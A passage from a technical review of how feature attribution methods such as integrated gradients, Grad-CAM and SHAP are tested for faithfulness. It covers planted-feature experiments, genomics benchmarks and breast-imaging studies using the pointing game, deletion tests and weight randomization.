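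The hubs had an average IG score of zero, and the highest scores were one step away. Gradient saliency gave TP53 and ESR1 scores of 0.035 and 0.040. Higgins and colleagues interpret the ring of high scores around an empty centre as a signature of disease hubs. A simpler explanation may be that IG gives a score of exactly zero to any gene whose input value equals the baseline, just as it does to a black pixel when the baseline is black. Gradient saliency does not force these scores to zero.

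IG's preference for hubs also depends partly on how many connections a gene has. Higgins and colleagues gave every gene a hub score, which is high when the attributions peak close to the gene and fade with distance. With IG, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the gene's number of connections. The model adds up neighbours' values, so a well-connected gene contributes to more sums and has more routes to the output. When Higgins and colleagues corrected for the number of connections, BRCA1 dropped from rank 900 to rank 2,037 on IG's list. For gradient saliency and LRP, the number of connections explained almost none of the variation in hub scores.

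These differences would affect what a biologist concluded about the disease. Higgins and colleagues applied each method to the same trained model and breast cancer data, then looked up the biological processes involving the 100 genes with the highest hub scores under each method. The genes from IG were mostly involved in building proteins, those from gradient saliency in signalling between nerve cells, and those from LRP in breaking down drugs and other foreign chemicals.

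## Experiments in which the right answer is known

When two attribution maps of a mammogram disagree, nobody can check which is right, because nobody knows exactly which pixels the network used. Experimenters can make this check possible by controlling which parts of the input can affect the prediction. If one map then marks a part that affects the prediction and another marks a part that cannot, the second map is wrong.

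In the simplest experiments, researchers plant a feature in the training data, train a network until it is accurate, and check whether the attribution maps mark the feature. This test can mislead because an accurate network may not have used the feature as intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network classified every training image correctly but used only the objects at the edge. A faithful map of this network would leave the centre blank, and the simple test would count that as an error.

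### Bird photographs with planted artefacts

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, guard against this by making everything except the planted feature useless. They take photographs of two similar bird species, keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. They then alter every image whose resulting label is positive, for example by adding a watermark. A network that ignores the alteration can be right at most $\max(r,1-r)$ of the time on average. At $r=0.5$ the bird carries no information about the label, so a network that reaches 95% accuracy on new images must be detecting the alteration.

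An earlier experiment placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that indicated the class, but kept the original labels. Zhou, Booth and colleagues found that a network trained on those images did well when shown only the animal, only the background, or both. A map that marked the animal could therefore have been right, even though the experiment counted it as wrong.

They trained 100 networks, each with one of five alterations: blurring, a change of brightness, a shift of hue, added noise or a watermark. For the roughly 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured the share of total attribution that fell inside the region the alteration could change. This share should be close to 100%, even for images without the alteration, because the absence of a watermark, for example, is also evidence.

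None of the five methods (gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the correct regions. SHAP did best, with 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, or 0.48 after correction for chance. Its success also depended on the alteration. As a network learned to rely on a watermark during training, SHAP's share rose steadily, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other methods and alterations. Several maps also showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead a reader about why a network made a negative prediction.

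The 100% target heavily penalizes maps with a faint background haze. Suppose the altered region covers 5% of the image and scores 10 per pixel, while every other pixel scores 1. The region would stand out clearly but hold only 34% of the attribution. Some attribution outside the region may also be correct, since a network could detect a brightened patch by comparing it with its surroundings. This objection applies less to watermarks, which have a recognizable shape.

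### Regions that cannot influence the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, designed a test that doesn't depend on what the network has learned. They arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid but pass each through the network separately, so the output for one photograph is unaffected by the other three. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, such as butterflies. When a method explains the output for the top-left butterfly, any positive score on the bottom-right one is an error.

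Gradient saliency, gradient times input and IG were nearly perfect on this test, and occlusion also did well. Grad-CAM marked both butterflies because its averaged gradients can't distinguish the two positions. RISE did poorly because, with random masks, it also credits pixels that only happened to be visible alongside the photograph that mattered.

The task was easy for the gradient methods, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Their success doesn't show that they pick out the right pixels within the connected photograph. In a second test, Rao and colleagues used photographs from four different classes and let all four influence the output. Gradient saliency, gradient times input and IG placed positive scores almost as often outside the right photograph as inside it. The right answer is less certain in this test, because a network may use features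 of a dog in one photograph as evidence for a different breed in another.

The second test also helps explain why Grad-CAM and IG conflict. Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network from the final convolutional layer onwards, while IG explains all of it. When Rao and colleagues applied both methods to the final layer, IG located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Blurring IG's pixel map had a similar effect. On one network, blurring raised the rank correlation between the two methods' localization scores from 0.3 to 0.78, so IG then succeeded and failed on largely the same images as Grad-CAM.

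Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand instead of training it. Their main network has 17 layers and counts the pixels of each colour to find the most common one, so every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally and the background doesn't matter. A method passed if its F1 score, which combines the share of attribution on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels found, was at least 0.5.

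IG failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour, a nearly black grey with a value of 20 out of 255 in each channel. Occlusion showed the same dependence. Whether IG's result with black counts as a failure is partly a matter of definition, because the network was not built to handle black. In one version, such colours cause unpredictable outputs, so changing a background pixel from black to dark grey can change the output, and IG is then correct to give that pixel a score. LIME passed or failed depending on the program that cut the image into segments. DeepLIFT/SHAP found the right pixels but confused those that raised the output with those that lowered it.

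### Prominent features attract attribution

Claims that an attribution map has revealed a network's shortcut are usually based on the map highlighting something suspicious. In a well-known 2019 example, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps highlight such features because the network relies on them or because they are easy to see.

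In one experiment, researchers trained networks on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. Test results confirmed that the networks trained on the first version used the watermark as a shortcut, since their AUC was 0.92 on similar images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer informative. The networks trained with uninformative watermarks scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test image.

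Clark and colleagues then divided the average attribution per pixel in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. They tested IG, Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. The ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one for every method and in all three groups of networks. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the network had learned from informative or useless watermarks explained only 2% to 3%. Many maps resembled the output of an edge filter, a short formula that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

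Reversing the colour code, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, reduced the watermark's attribution under Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, and under IG for the networks trained with watermarks. For IG with a baseline of zero, this reversal amounts to replacing a black baseline with a white one, so the result is the same baseline effect seen in the small models. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still marked the watermark.

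The maps in this study may still be faithful. To ignore a translucent watermark over a dog's ear, a network has to detect it and cancel it out, and a faithful map could show this. Networks trained without watermarks gave them the most attribution, and watermarks did disturb these networks slightly, lowering their AUC from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one. A map can therefore correctly show that the output responds to the watermark even if the network learned nothing from it. However, this doesn't help someone who uses the map to look for shortcuts, because a network that depends on the watermark and one that has learned to discount it produce nearly the same map.

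### Tasks with AND, OR and XOR

The right answer can be known more exactly for logical rules than for photographs. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained small convolutional networks and transformers on 21 datasets built from three rules. AND is true if all its inputs are true, OR if at least one is, and XOR, as they define it, if exactly one is. Each dataset also contains inputs that never affect the answer. Because the researchers can list every possible combination of inputs, they know which inputs are needed to determine the answer in each case. If both inputs of an OR are true, for example, either is enough, so a good map has to mark at least one of them.

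A case counts as a failure if the map scores a needed input below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. The table gives the failure rates for networks with 100% accuracy, averaged so that the answers "true" and "false" count equally.

| Method | Cases with needed information missed |
|---|---|
| IG | 26% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 28% |
| Deconvolution | 32% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% |
| Feature permutation | 35% |
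| KernelSHAP | 45% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50% |

The other six methods, mostly versions of LRP and attention scores for transformers, failed in 35% to 53% of cases. No method was reliable in any scenario the researchers examined, and every method did poorly on XOR, where the effect of one input depends on the others. Most methods missed more when several inputs were needed together than when any one was enough, but the reverse was true of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

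The criterion is strict, though. With two needed inputs and two irrelevant ones, random scores fail to rank both needed inputs on top in 83% of cases, so the better methods are probably well above chance. The networks may also cause some of the failures, since Schwenke and Atzmueller note that an irrelevant input can slightly change a network's numerical output without changing its answer.

### Planted motifs in DNA

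For DNA, researchers insert known motifs into random sequences and train a network to recognize them. What the network has to learn depends on the negative examples. In *Learning and interpreting the gene regulatory grammar in a deep learning framework*, Chen and Capra (2020) simulated 30,000 enhancers (stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity) with twelve different arrangements of binding sites. If the negative sequences lacked the motifs, a network could succeed by spotting single motifs, without learning any arrangement. They therefore made negatives by moving the same binding sites to the wrong places. The network then classified the sequences almost perfectly, and the gradients of a late layer assigned 85% of the binding sites to the right arrangement. With unsuitable negatives, the network did not learn the arrangements accurately, so no attribution method could have recovered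 them from it.

Even with a well-designed task, equally accurate networks can produce maps of very different quality. In *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (2022), Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues trained 390 networks to distinguish 200-letter sequences with at least three planted core motifs from sequences with other motifs. For the 327 most accurate networks, they divided the average attribution on the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. This ratio varied widely and did not correlate with accuracy on new sequences. The main results used gradient saliency, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad led to similar conclusions.

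With real DNA nobody can compute that ratio, so Majdandzic and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs no known answer. They reasoned that real motifs recur across many maps, whereas noise differs from one map to the next. Their simpler measure takes roughly the top 10% of positions in each map, counts the six-letter words found there, and compares their frequencies $p(w)$ with the frequencies $q(w)$ in all sequences:

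$$D=\sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

If the highlighted letters are a random sample, the two sets of frequencies are similar and $D$ is near zero. A word that makes up 5% of the highlighted words but 0.1% of all words adds about 0.2 to $D$. A second measure is based on whether the gradients for the four letters point in the same few directions. Both measures correlated positively, but imperfectly, with the quality of the maps.

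The researchers then applied the measures to 26 networks that predict how accessible human DNA is. The most accurate networks did not have the most consistent maps. Among networks with similar accuracy, the more consistent maps showed known motifs more clearly, though the researchers judged this only by eye. Consistency has its own bias, because a network that has learned a few motifs well can score higher than one that has learned many. A network that relied on the same irrelevant pattern in every sequence would also score well.

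Some more recent work also plants motifs, but not to compare methods. *BaGGLS* (2025), which looks for motifs that act together, applies only integrated gradients to five networks with an average AUC of 0.91, so its experiment can't show which method is right when methods disagree.

### Simulated variants for height

Reynolds and Pan measured recall and precision as well as the variation between retrained networks. They added 400 artificial variants to the real genetic data of about 300,000 people and treated these as the correct answers. They generated the variants from the participants' heights, so that each variant or interacting pair had a small correlation with height, between 0.018 and 0.070.

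Of the 400 variants, 100 were additive (each copy has the same effect), 100 were dominant (one copy has the full effect), and 100 were recessive (two copies are needed for an effect). The other 100 formed 50 pairs that had an effect only in combination. Recall is the share of these 400 variants that a method ranked in its top 1% of all variants.

Reynolds and Pan had to estimate precision differently, because nobody knows all the variants that affect height. They trained another network on the real variants plus an equal number of decoys, which were copies of the real variants shuffled between people. They assumed that real variants that don't affect height would reach the top of the list as often as decoys, and estimated precision as one minus the ratio of decoys to real variants in that part of the list.

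The table gives the results for the top 1%. Variability is the spread across the ten retrained networks, relative to the mean. The composite score combines recall, precision and stability. The last row shows a standard linear analysis without a network.

| Method | Recall: dominant | Recall: recessive | Recall: pairs | Recall: all | Precision | Variability | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
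| Gradient saliency | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Gradient saliency with SmoothGrad | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| IG, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | 0.39–0.40 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.45–0.46 | 0.53 |
| The same three with SmoothGrad | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Linear analysis | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | – | – | – |

Every method found all the additive variants. Gradient saliency had the highest composite score. IG, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP gave almost identical results, and without smoothing they missed most of the dominant variants.

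The use of a baseline may explain this gap. The baseline was the most common version of each variant, so IG and DeepLIFT give a score of zero to anyone who has that version. Only 10 to 14% of people carried a given artificial dominant variant, so about seven in eight contributed nothing to its average score. At a common real variant, half of the participants may differ from the baseline. IG therefore ranks a variant partly by how many people differ from the baseline, while gradient saliency doesn't. SmoothGrad adds noise that moves everyone's data away from the baseline, and recall for dominant variants rose to 0.99, as expected. Koenen and Wright also found plain gradients good at detecting relevant features.

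The low recall for recessive variants and pairs is harder to interpret because Reynolds and Pan didn't check separately whether the network had learned these effects. All the methods found about 20% of the variants in pairs, which may mean that the network had learned only those.

### Whether any ranking holds

| Test | Did best | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | SHAP | All five methods on some alterations |
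| Disconnected photographs | Gradient saliency, IG, occlusion | Grad-CAM, RISE |
| Hand-set weights | IG and occlusion with the true baseline | IG and occlusion from black, LIME with poor segments, DeepLIFT/SHAP on signs |
| Informative or useless watermarks | None | All five methods |
| Logic tasks | IG | All 14 methods, Grad-CAM++ and KernelSHAP more than most |
| Simulated height variants | Gradient saliency | IG, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP without smoothing |

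No ranking of the methods holds across these tests. IG missed needed information least often on the logic tasks but tied for last on the height data. SHAP did best on the bird photographs, but KernelSHAP missed needed information in almost half of the logic cases. The tests measure different things, and they also use different versions and settings of the methods. A method that ranks variants by how strongly a network's output responds to them should do well on the height data, while the bird test penalizes gradient saliency for every faint score outside the altered region.

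The work from 2025 and 2026 supports the older conclusion that no method is reliable in every setting, and it makes some earlier successes less convincing. If networks that use a watermark and networks that discount it produce similar maps, a map may mark a planted watermark simply because the watermark is visible. This could be why watermarks in the bird experiments were easier to detect when present than when missing.

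Failures in these experiments carry over to tumours and real genomes better than successes do. Grad-CAM averages its gradients in the same way on a mammogram as on a grid of butterflies, so it can mark a structure that resembles the evidence but had no effect on the network's output. IG's formula gives zero to any value equal to the baseline, whatever the data. A high score for finding a watermark is little evidence that a method works on tumours, which have blurred edges, vary in shape and often affect the surrounding tissue. Many tumours are also brighter than the tissue around them on a mammogram, so a map that follows brightness would mark them whether or not the network used them.

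A more relevant test would plant the kind of feature that matters in practice. Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers train a network that has to use a known feature and test their attribution methods on it before explaining the real network. For breast images, this could mean assigning labels at random and inserting an artificial mass in the positive images. Sengupta and Anastasio came close to this design with simulated mammograms, but they didn't score their six maps against the inserted tumour.

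In genomics, random letters around a planted motif lack the partial motifs and skewed letter frequencies of real DNA. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) tried to narrow this gap in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*. Scores for different planted motifs also can't be compared directly. Han and Kim found that the overlap expected by chance differs up to 3.6-fold among 268 transcription factors because their motifs and sequence windows vary in length. Real height variants are harder to tell apart than the artificial ones were, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together and a network can use one in place of another.

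The right answer is partly known for some real sequences. Chen and Capra applied their method to mouse enhancers from 12 tissues and recovered a group of three transcription factors, TBX5, NKX2-5 and GATA4, that biologists already knew to act together in the heart.

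## Testing breast image maps against lesion outlines and by deleting pixels

Researchers don't know which pixels a network used in a real breast image, so they test attribution maps indirectly. They either compare the map with a radiologist's outline of the lesion, which measures plausibility, or delete the highest-scoring pixels and check whether the prediction changes, which measures faithfulness. Neither test has shown one attribution method to be best for breast images. The best-performing method varies with the network, the scoring rule and the values that replace the deleted pixels.

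### The pointing game

The simplest localization test is the pointing game. A program finds the highest-scoring pixel of the map and counts a hit if that pixel lies on the lesion or within a set distance of it. The score is the share of images with a hit.

Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, used this game on screening mammograms from three hospitals. Of the 2,992 women, 1,496 had cancer, and three radiologists drew boxes around their lesions. The researchers trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on three quarters of the women and kept the other 748 for testing. The network detected 69% of the cancers in the test set. Among the women with cancer, the peak of the map fell on the lesion 41% of the time for Grad-CAM, 35% for Eigen-CAM and 30% for Grad-CAM++. Counting only the cancers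 that the network had detected changed these figures by at most one percentage point.

The study gives no chance level, but we can make a rough estimate. The images measured 512 by 512 pixels, and a peak up to 15 pixels outside the box still counted as a hit, which nearly triples the target area for a 40 by 40 box. If the breast filled half of the image, a random peak inside the breast would hit this target 3.6% of the time, or 13% of the time for a 100 by 100 box. All three methods probably do much better than random peaks, but they may not beat a map that always points to the part of the breast where lesions are most common. Jaheen cites a study of calcium in the heart's arteries in which a map of typical lesion positions outscored trained classifiers.

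Cerekci and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three methods. This is surprising, because the test set contained about 374 women with cancer, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap between 41% and 30% in a group of that size. Eigen-CAM extracts the dominant pattern from the responses of the last convolutional layer without using the output under study, so it would give the same map for "cancer" and "no cancer". Its score was still close to Grad-CAM's, which suggests that a method can find many lesions without any information about why the network made its prediction.

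Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, used a single attribution method, Grad-CAM, to compare four published cancer detectors. They tested the detectors on mammograms of 191 Finnish women whose cancer had been found at screening and 191 healthy women matched by age. They converted each map into a marked area using the threshold that gave the largest possible overlap with the radiologists' outline. Even so, the median Dice coefficient ranged from only 4.2% to 38.0%. The most accurate detector had the lowest overlap. Its AUC was about 0.69, while the other three had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.57.

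Pertuz and colleagues concluded that the best detector draws on large regions of the breast and doesn't depend mainly on the lesion. The overlap figures can't establish this, though it may be true. If the threshold can be set freely, even a map with no information can mark the whole breast, which gives a Dice coefficient of 2.6% for a lesion that covers 1.3% of the breast, the median in Jaheen's data. The best detector's 4.2% is hardly higher, so its Grad-CAM maps contained very little information about where the lesion was. Either the detector ignored the lesion, or it used the lesion and Grad-CAM failed to show this. The link between accuracy and low overlap is also based on only four detectors, three of which did little better than guessing on these images.

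### How a map can hit the lesion and still mislead

Even a perfectly faithful map can pass the pointing game when most of the evidence lies outside the lesion. Suppose a malignancy score of 2 points consists of 0.5 from a lesion that covers 1.3% of the breast and 1.5 from the texture of the other tissue. An average lesion pixel then contributes about 25 times as much as an average pixel elsewhere, so the map peaks on the lesion even though three quarters of the score comes from the rest of the breast.

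An unfaithful map can also mark the lesion just by highlighting bright areas, and there is some evidence that Grad-CAM maps do this. In *Solving the Needle-in-a-Haystack Problem in Mammography Vision-Language Model with Differentiable Subset Sampling* (2026), the Grad-CAM maps of several mammography models often marked bright areas that only resembled a finding, or conspicuous but irrelevant structures such as the nipple. The maps of one model, MaMA, spread over much of the breast and located findings poorly, although its classification performance was competitive. The researchers suspect that the model used shortcuts.

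Asking radiologists to rate the maps, as Rafferty and colleagues did, has the same limitation. Testing whether a network relies on the lesion requires changing the lesion and running the network again. Jaheen used the surrounding tissue to fill in each lesion and a 5-mm margin around it, then compared the drop in the malignancy score with the average drop after filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast.

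### Are the maps worse for dense breasts?

This check was part of a larger study of fairness. Dense breast tissue can hide lesions on a mammogram because both often look white. If attribution maps also get worse as density rises, the patients whose images are hardest to read will receive the least reliable explanations. Jaheen tested this on 1,345 malignant views from 751 patients; 632 of the views showed dense breasts. The maps came from Grad-CAM, IG and occlusion, each applied to three types of convolutional network (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T). Jaheen trained each type five times on different groups of patients, so that every view could be explained with a network not trained on that patient's images.

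Besides the pointing game, Jaheen used a score called the energy lift:

$$\lambda=\log_2\frac{E/|M|}{(1-E)/|B\setminus M|}$$

Here $E$ is the lesion's share of the positive attribution, $|M|$ is the area of the lesion and $|B\setminus M|$ is the area of the rest of the breast. The fraction compares the attribution per pixel inside and outside the lesion. A uniform map scores 0 for a lesion of any size, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. If a lesion covers 1.3% of the breast and receives 5% of the attribution, the ratio is 4 and the energy lift is 2 bits. (In practice, Jaheen mixed 1% of a uniform map into each map to keep the logarithm finite.)

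Before adjustment, all three methods did worse in dense breasts. Grad-CAM's peak hit 44% of lesions there and 58% in other breasts, although a random peak would have hit slightly more often in the dense ones. But calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% in the others, and the maps scored 1.81 bits lower on calcifications than on solid masses. Jaheen therefore adjusted the comparison for lesion type, lesion size, breast size and several other factors. The table gives the energy lift in dense breasts minus the lift in other breasts, in bits.

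| Analysis | Grad-CAM | IG | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −0.86 | −0.62 | −1.27 |
| Same adjustment for all methods (primary test) | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.56 |
| Separate adjustment for each method (exploratory) | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.24 |

In the primary test, only occlusion showed a significant gap. Its gap of −0.56 bit means that the ratio of attribution inside the lesion to attribution outside it was 32% lower in dense breasts. With a separate adjustment for each method, no gap was significant.

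The choice of adjustment affects how much of a gap appears to come from density. The share of calcifications differs by 27 percentage points between the groups, so in a simplified calculation, the common penalty of 1.81 bits per calcification accounts for about 0.49 bit of any gap. If the true penalty for occlusion were 3 bits, calcifications would account for 0.81 bit of its gap, and the common adjustment would leave 0.32 bit that looks like an effect of density. A statistical check clearly favoured separate adjustments, but Jaheen made them after the main analysis, so they are weaker evidence than a planned test. They also don't prove that occlusion is fair, since the resulting 95% interval runs from −0.71 to 0.23 bit.

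The results also depended on the network. Occlusion's gap in the primary test was −1.19 bits for EfficientNet and −0.52 for ConvNeXt but only −0.07 for ResNet-50, so testing ResNet-50 alone would have shown almost no gap.

Analysts can also reasonably disagree about whether to adjust for lesion type at all. If dense tissue hides masses, so that the cancers found in dense breasts are more often calcifications, then lesion type is part of how density affects the maps, and adjusting for it removes some of the real effect. When Jaheen adjusted only for breast size, the view and a marker of the scanner or site, Grad-CAM had a gap of −0.51 bit, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The same Grad-CAM maps can therefore look fair or unfair depending on whether the analyst adjusts for lesion type, and either choice is defensible.

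In the reliance check, the networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment. A map that gives the lesion less attribution in a dense breast may correctly show this lower reliance, in which case a better attribution method wouldn't close the gap.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion tests on images work like those on DNA, with patches in place of letters. The usual procedure, which Poolpol and colleagues follow, has four steps:

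1. Divide the image into patches and rank them by their attribution.
2. Replace the top 5% of patches with a fill value, such as black, and record the network's confidence in its prediction.
3. Replace the next 5% and record the confidence again, until no patch is left.
4. Plot confidence against the share of patches replaced and compute the area under the curve. As on DNA, a small area is good.

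An insertion test restores the patches to an empty image in the same order, so a large area is good.

The two tests can favour different rankings of the same features, as in the earlier model $\min(1,x_1+x_2)+0.3x_3$, where either copy of a motif is enough to bring the first term to 1. The table gives the area under the curve for three rankings, counting each deleted or restored feature as one step.

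| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 2.65 | 2.25 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 2.95 | 2.95 |

The third ranking is the best on insertion and the worst on deletion. Restoring one copy of the motif and then $x_3$ raises the output quickly, but lowering it quickly requires deleting both copies first. No ranking is best on both tests because of the redundancy in the model, not a mistake in either calculation.

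Deleting pixels also creates unnatural images. A mammogram with black squares in the middle of the breast is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may change because of the squares and not because tissue is missing. In a 2019 benchmark, Hooker and colleagues dealt with this by retraining the network on images with the pixels deleted. Several attribution methods then did little better than random rankings. However, the retrained network is not the one the maps explain. ROAD, a later procedure, replaces each deleted pixel with a value interpolated from its neighbours, which avoids sharp edges.

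Jaheen used ROAD to remove between 1% and 20% of the breast pixels, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring ones. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first lowered the malignancy score more in 94% to 99% of views, depending on the method and the breast density. Grad-CAM, IG and occlusion all passed, so the test can't resolve disagreements between them. A map that followed bright tissue might also pass, because filling in bright tissue probably changes a mammogram more than filling in fat.

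### The fill value in breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues tested how much the fill value matters. They used a public collection of 1,022 breast MRI scans and kept 116 for testing. The transformer they explained classified 57% of the test scans correctly across the three classes. They replaced patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, and also tried attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's calculations without filling it in.

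The next table gives the deletion areas for three attribution methods and for a random order of patches. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers with gradients. HiResCAM is similar to Grad-CAM, but it multiplies gradients and responses cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first.

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
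|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better than Grad-CAM when deleted pixels were replaced with black. Grad-CAM did better with white and with the darkest value, and the two methods tied when attention masking was used instead. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. That overstates the effect for these top two methods, because their scores differ by at most 0.010, within the confidence intervals.

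The larger effect is that the test failed with black patches, where every method scored about the same as a random order. The black value was ten standard deviations below the average brightness, far darker than anything in the test scans. A score of 0.355 is close to one third, the average confidence in the correct class that a model would have if it ignored the scan. A few black patches may therefore have been enough to make the network's output nearly independent of the remaining tissue. Using the darkest value in each scan avoided most of this problem, and the best methods then did far better than a random order.

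This weakness extends beyond breast MRI. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026) cites work in which deletion tests could not reliably distinguish some methods for vision transformers from random rankings. One response is to average over several fills, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does with black, the mean colour and a blurred copy of the image. Averaging avoids having to pick one fill, but it hides any case where the ranking of the methods depends on the fill.

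Grad-CAM explains one output at a time, such as "malignant", while a map of raw attention weights is the same for every output. A deletion test tracks the model's confidence in one class, so it favours methods that produce a separate map for each class. To make the comparison on MRI scans fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged those methods' maps over all three classes, which removed the class-specific information.

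With attention masking, Gradient Attention Rollout's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.409, almost the same as the 0.407 for the last layer's attention weights. Its whole advantage over that simpler method came from using class information. Grad-CAM fell from joint first to last, at 0.475, not far from the 0.512 for a random order. This drop may exaggerate Grad-CAM's weakness. The averaged versions use absolute gradients, which count evidence against a class as evidence for it, and this may affect Grad-CAM more than the other methods.

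### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced the weight randomization test, which checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and computes the map again. If the new map looks like the old one, the original map can't be strong evidence about what the network learned. In a companion test, the tester trains the network on shuffled labels and makes the same comparison. Several widely used methods produced similar maps in both conditions, and this finding did much to shift the field away from judging maps by eye.

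Passing the weight-randomization test shows little, because a method that produced new noise for every set of weights would also pass. Researchers disagree about how to interpret a failure. Consider a linear model that multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i and sums the results. Gradient times input gives the scores $w_ix_i$, which are exactly the pixels' contributions, and this remains true if random numbers replace the weights. Both maps are zero wherever the image is black and tend to have their largest scores where it is bright, so they may look alike, and the method may fail the test even though each map is faithful to its own model.

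The test is still useful as a control. Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers who publish maps report a test with random weights, shuffled labels, or both. They argue that a method largely insensitive to the weights shouldn't be the only evidence for strong claims about a particular model. Jaheen used random weights to check whether the density gap came from the images alone. The Grad-CAM and IG maps of randomized networks showed no gap, so the gap in the trained networks' maps depended on what those networks had learned.

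### Two comparisons on breast ultrasound

*Architecture-aware Robustness Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Thanusanth, Thuseethan and colleagues, 2026) applies nine attribution methods to nine networks trained on breast ultrasound images. Despite its title, the study measures only how well the maps match the lesion outlines, using the pointing game, the Jaccard index and coverage (the share of the lesion that the map marks). The table shows the number of networks on which each method scored best.

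| Measure | Methods with the best score |
|---|---|
| Pointing game | SHAP 2, IG 2, gradient saliency 2, guided backpropagation 2, SHAP and IG tied on 1 |
| Jaccard index | SHAP 8, gradient saliency 1 |
| Coverage | SHAP 4, occlusion 2, LIME 1, gradient saliency 1, Grad-CAM 1 |

Thanusanth and colleagues correctly conclude that no method is best across all networks and measures, but SHAP's eight wins on the Jaccard index are more consistent than this suggests. The wins in the pointing game are much less secure. All the scores are multiples of 1/68, which suggests the test set had only 68 images. On ConvNeXt, IG won with 29 hits, while SHAP and gradient saliency had 28 each.

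A map can score high on coverage by marking too much, since a map that marks the entire image covers the entire lesion. On one transformer, LIME had the highest coverage of the nine methods and the lowest score in the pointing game. Its pointing scores across the nine networks ranged from 6% to 18%. The study doesn't report chance levels, but these scores might be no better than chance if the lesions filled about a tenth of the image on average.

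Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, tested eleven methods on ordinary photographs and ten collections of medical images. One collection consists of small breast ultrasound images, with 156 in the test set. The benchmark combines six measures, including deletion, insertion and how much a map changes when noise is added to the image. One of the eleven methods, a version of IG that follows random directions, serves as a deliberately weak control. These are some of the results for a ResNet-50 on the ultrasound images:

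| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.411 | 0.474 |
| IG | 0.801 | 0.832 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.915 | 0.855 |
| IG along random directions | 0.919 | 0.868 |

Grad-CAM scored best of all eleven methods on deletion and worst on insertion. The control, a deliberately weak method, scored worst on deletion but second best on insertion, so the insertion score can't be measuring faithfulness well on these images.

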